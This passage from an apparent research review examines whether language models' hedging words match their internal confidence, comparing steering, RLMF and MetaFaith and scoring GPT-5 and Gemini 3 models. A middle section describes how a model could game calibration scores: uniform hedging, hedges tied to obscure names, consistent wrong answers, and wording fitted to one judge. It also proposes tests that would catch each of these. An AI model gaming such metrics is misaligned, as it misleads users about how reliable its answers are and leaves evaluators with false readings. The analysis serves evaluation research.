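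Steering changes the model's internal activations while it writes. *Calibrating verbal uncertainty as a linear feature to reduce hallucinations* (Ji and colleagues, 2025) treats hedging as a direction in those activations that can be strengthened or weakened. According to Liu and colleagues, the method needs access to the model's weights and depends on predefined probes, which limits its use on new kinds of text. Neither study compared it with the other methods, so the table has no comparable figures for its effect on accuracy or factual calibration. Yona and colleagues (2026) still list it with prompting and fine-tuning as a promising approach.

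The Brier scores in the table compare correctness with the model's consistency across repeated answers, not with its wording. A lower score after training means that consistency has become a better guide to correctness. It does not show that readers who trust the firmly worded answers will be right more often.

### What optimising the score can produce

A model optimized for a calibration score may improve that score without learning to describe its uncertainty. Published results already contain hints of several ways this can happen.

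#### Hedging as a style

The simplest shortcut to a high score is to sound cautious in every answer. If a prompt made a model begin every answer with "probably", rated at about 0.69, its cMFG would be 0.71 with answers in all ten bands. That is higher than any of the 14 models averaged with MetaFaith. The MetaFaith averages also lie within 0.06 of one another, even though the models range from 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. This could be because the prompts mainly set a common level of caution.

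One of the 12 other strategies in the 2025 study comes close to testing this. Its prompt gave models a "shy and bashful personality" and instructed them to lean towards caution, especially when uncertain. Qwen2.5-7B rose from 0.58 to 0.62, the same score it got with worked examples or detailed instructions about conveying confidence. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-Mini scored slightly lower with this prompt, so tone alone does not always help.

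A good test of a new method would be to compare it with a placebo prompt, which tells the model to use one fixed hedge in every answer. The evaluator scores those answers in the usual way. If the new method scores no better than the placebo, its gain may come from style alone. Shuffling the decisiveness ratings is an alternative that takes less work.

Liu and colleagues acknowledge that faithfulness scores don't penalise repeated hedges, and give this as one reason for rewriting answers in a separate step. In their human comparison, annotators preferred the rewritten answers to those from Eikema and colleagues' method at least 95% of the time for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability. These preferences don't measure how accurately the answers convey the model's confidence.

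#### Hedges tied to rare names

A model trained on PopQA could also learn to hedge whenever a name is obscure. Suppose it answers 100 questions about famous people, all with a confidence of 0.9, and 100 about obscure people, half with a confidence of 0.1 and half with 0.7. If its decisiveness is 0.9 for every famous name and 0.4 for every obscure one, its MFG is 0.85. Yet its wording doesn't distinguish stable answers from unstable ones among the obscure names, where readers most need help.

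To detect this, the evaluator can group questions by how well known their subjects are and calculate the correlation between decisiveness and confidence within each group. The evaluator can also test exceptions, such as obscure people about whom the model always gives the same answer and famous people about whom its answers vary.

RLMF passes a weaker version of this test. When Liu and colleagues used RLMF to train on mathematical word problems instead of PopQA, the average cMFG\* for stated numbers was still 0.80 for Llama and 0.81 for Qwen3. A model can learn little about rare names from word problems. But the earlier supervised training did include PopQA, so the test does not rule out the shortcut.

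#### Consistency without knowledge

Training can change the model's confidence as well as its wording. Suppose a model names Lisbon in 12 of 20 answers and Porto in the other eight. It could earn full marks either by saying "Lisbon" with a decisiveness of 0.6 or by learning to say "Lisbon" every time with no hedge. If the correct answer is Porto, the second solution would make the model wrong every time and remove any visible sign of doubt.

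Rewards for correct answers discourage this. In a smaller experiment with Llama on PopQA, Liu and colleagues removed the correctness reward, which had only a twelfth of the weight of the faithfulness reward. Accuracy fell from 39% to 27%, and the Brier score rose from 0.51 to 0.61. Evaluators should therefore report the distribution of intrinsic confidence before and after training, along with the number of false answers the model gives firmly and repeatedly.

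#### Wording fitted to one judge

In the MetaFaith study, the model and its judge received some of the same survey values for words such as "probably" (0.687 in the model's prompt and 0.689 in the judge's). A model could score higher because of this overlap without becoming any clearer to people. The overlap probably had little effect on the headline result, because on PopQA the list of values raised scores by at most about 0.04 when the prompt already told the model it had good self-knowledge.

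The problem is more serious in RLMF, where Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite both adds the hedges and rates how decisive they sound. Gani and colleagues found that this model's ratings of short answers typically differed from people's by at least 0.17. If errors of that size were unrelated to its choice of hedges, replacing numbers with words would have lowered Qwen3's score from 0.83 to about 0.78, but the score stayed at 0.83. Gemini may choose and rate hedges by the same convention, which people don't entirely follow.

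Liu and colleagues repeated the usual checks against human ratings for this judge and also tried GPT-5-Mini as the writer. They did not have a second, independent judge rate the same rewritten answers. Ratings from human readers would be an even better test, at least for a few hundred sentences. A method that really improves the wording should keep most of its advantage under either test.

### Scores for newer models

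The newest commercial models in these three studies are GPT-5, Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Liu and colleagues tested in 2026. All three have successors, so their scores should not be applied to the models OpenAI and Google now offer. None of the studies scored a Claude model's answers.

| Model | cMFG | cMFG\* | Accuracy | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.54 | 0.70 | 78% | 0.15 |
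| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.59 | 0.66 | 72% | 0.16 |
| GPT-5 | 0.51 | 0.61 | 69% | 0.19 |

Gemini 3 Flash ranks first on cMFG, but Gemini 3.1 Pro ranks first on cMFG\* for the same answers. Gemini 3.1 Pro's cMFG\* of 0.70 doesn't show that it hedged well, because a model that never hedged would get the same score if its confidence were spread evenly from 0.4 to 1.0.

The results for individual datasets raise the same doubt. GPT-5 scored 0.50 on PopQA and 0.52 on SimpleQA, where the questions are obscure and a model should hedge, but 0.77 on SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tasks. If GPT-5 was highly consistent on SuperGLUE, it would have scored high there just by wording its answers firmly.

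Liu and colleagues report that their trained 8-billion-parameter models are 17% to 37% more faithful than these much larger ones. However, they trained their own models for this score and only prompted the larger ones. In the prompt, the researchers told the larger models that they had high metacognitive sensitivity and should hedge when uncertain, but left out the list of hedges that had worked best in 2025. They also turned reasoning off, or set it to the minimum where they could not.

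GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models were all told to hedge, so an evaluator who wants to know how they word answers for ordinary users would have to repeat the test with a plain prompt and the products' default settings.
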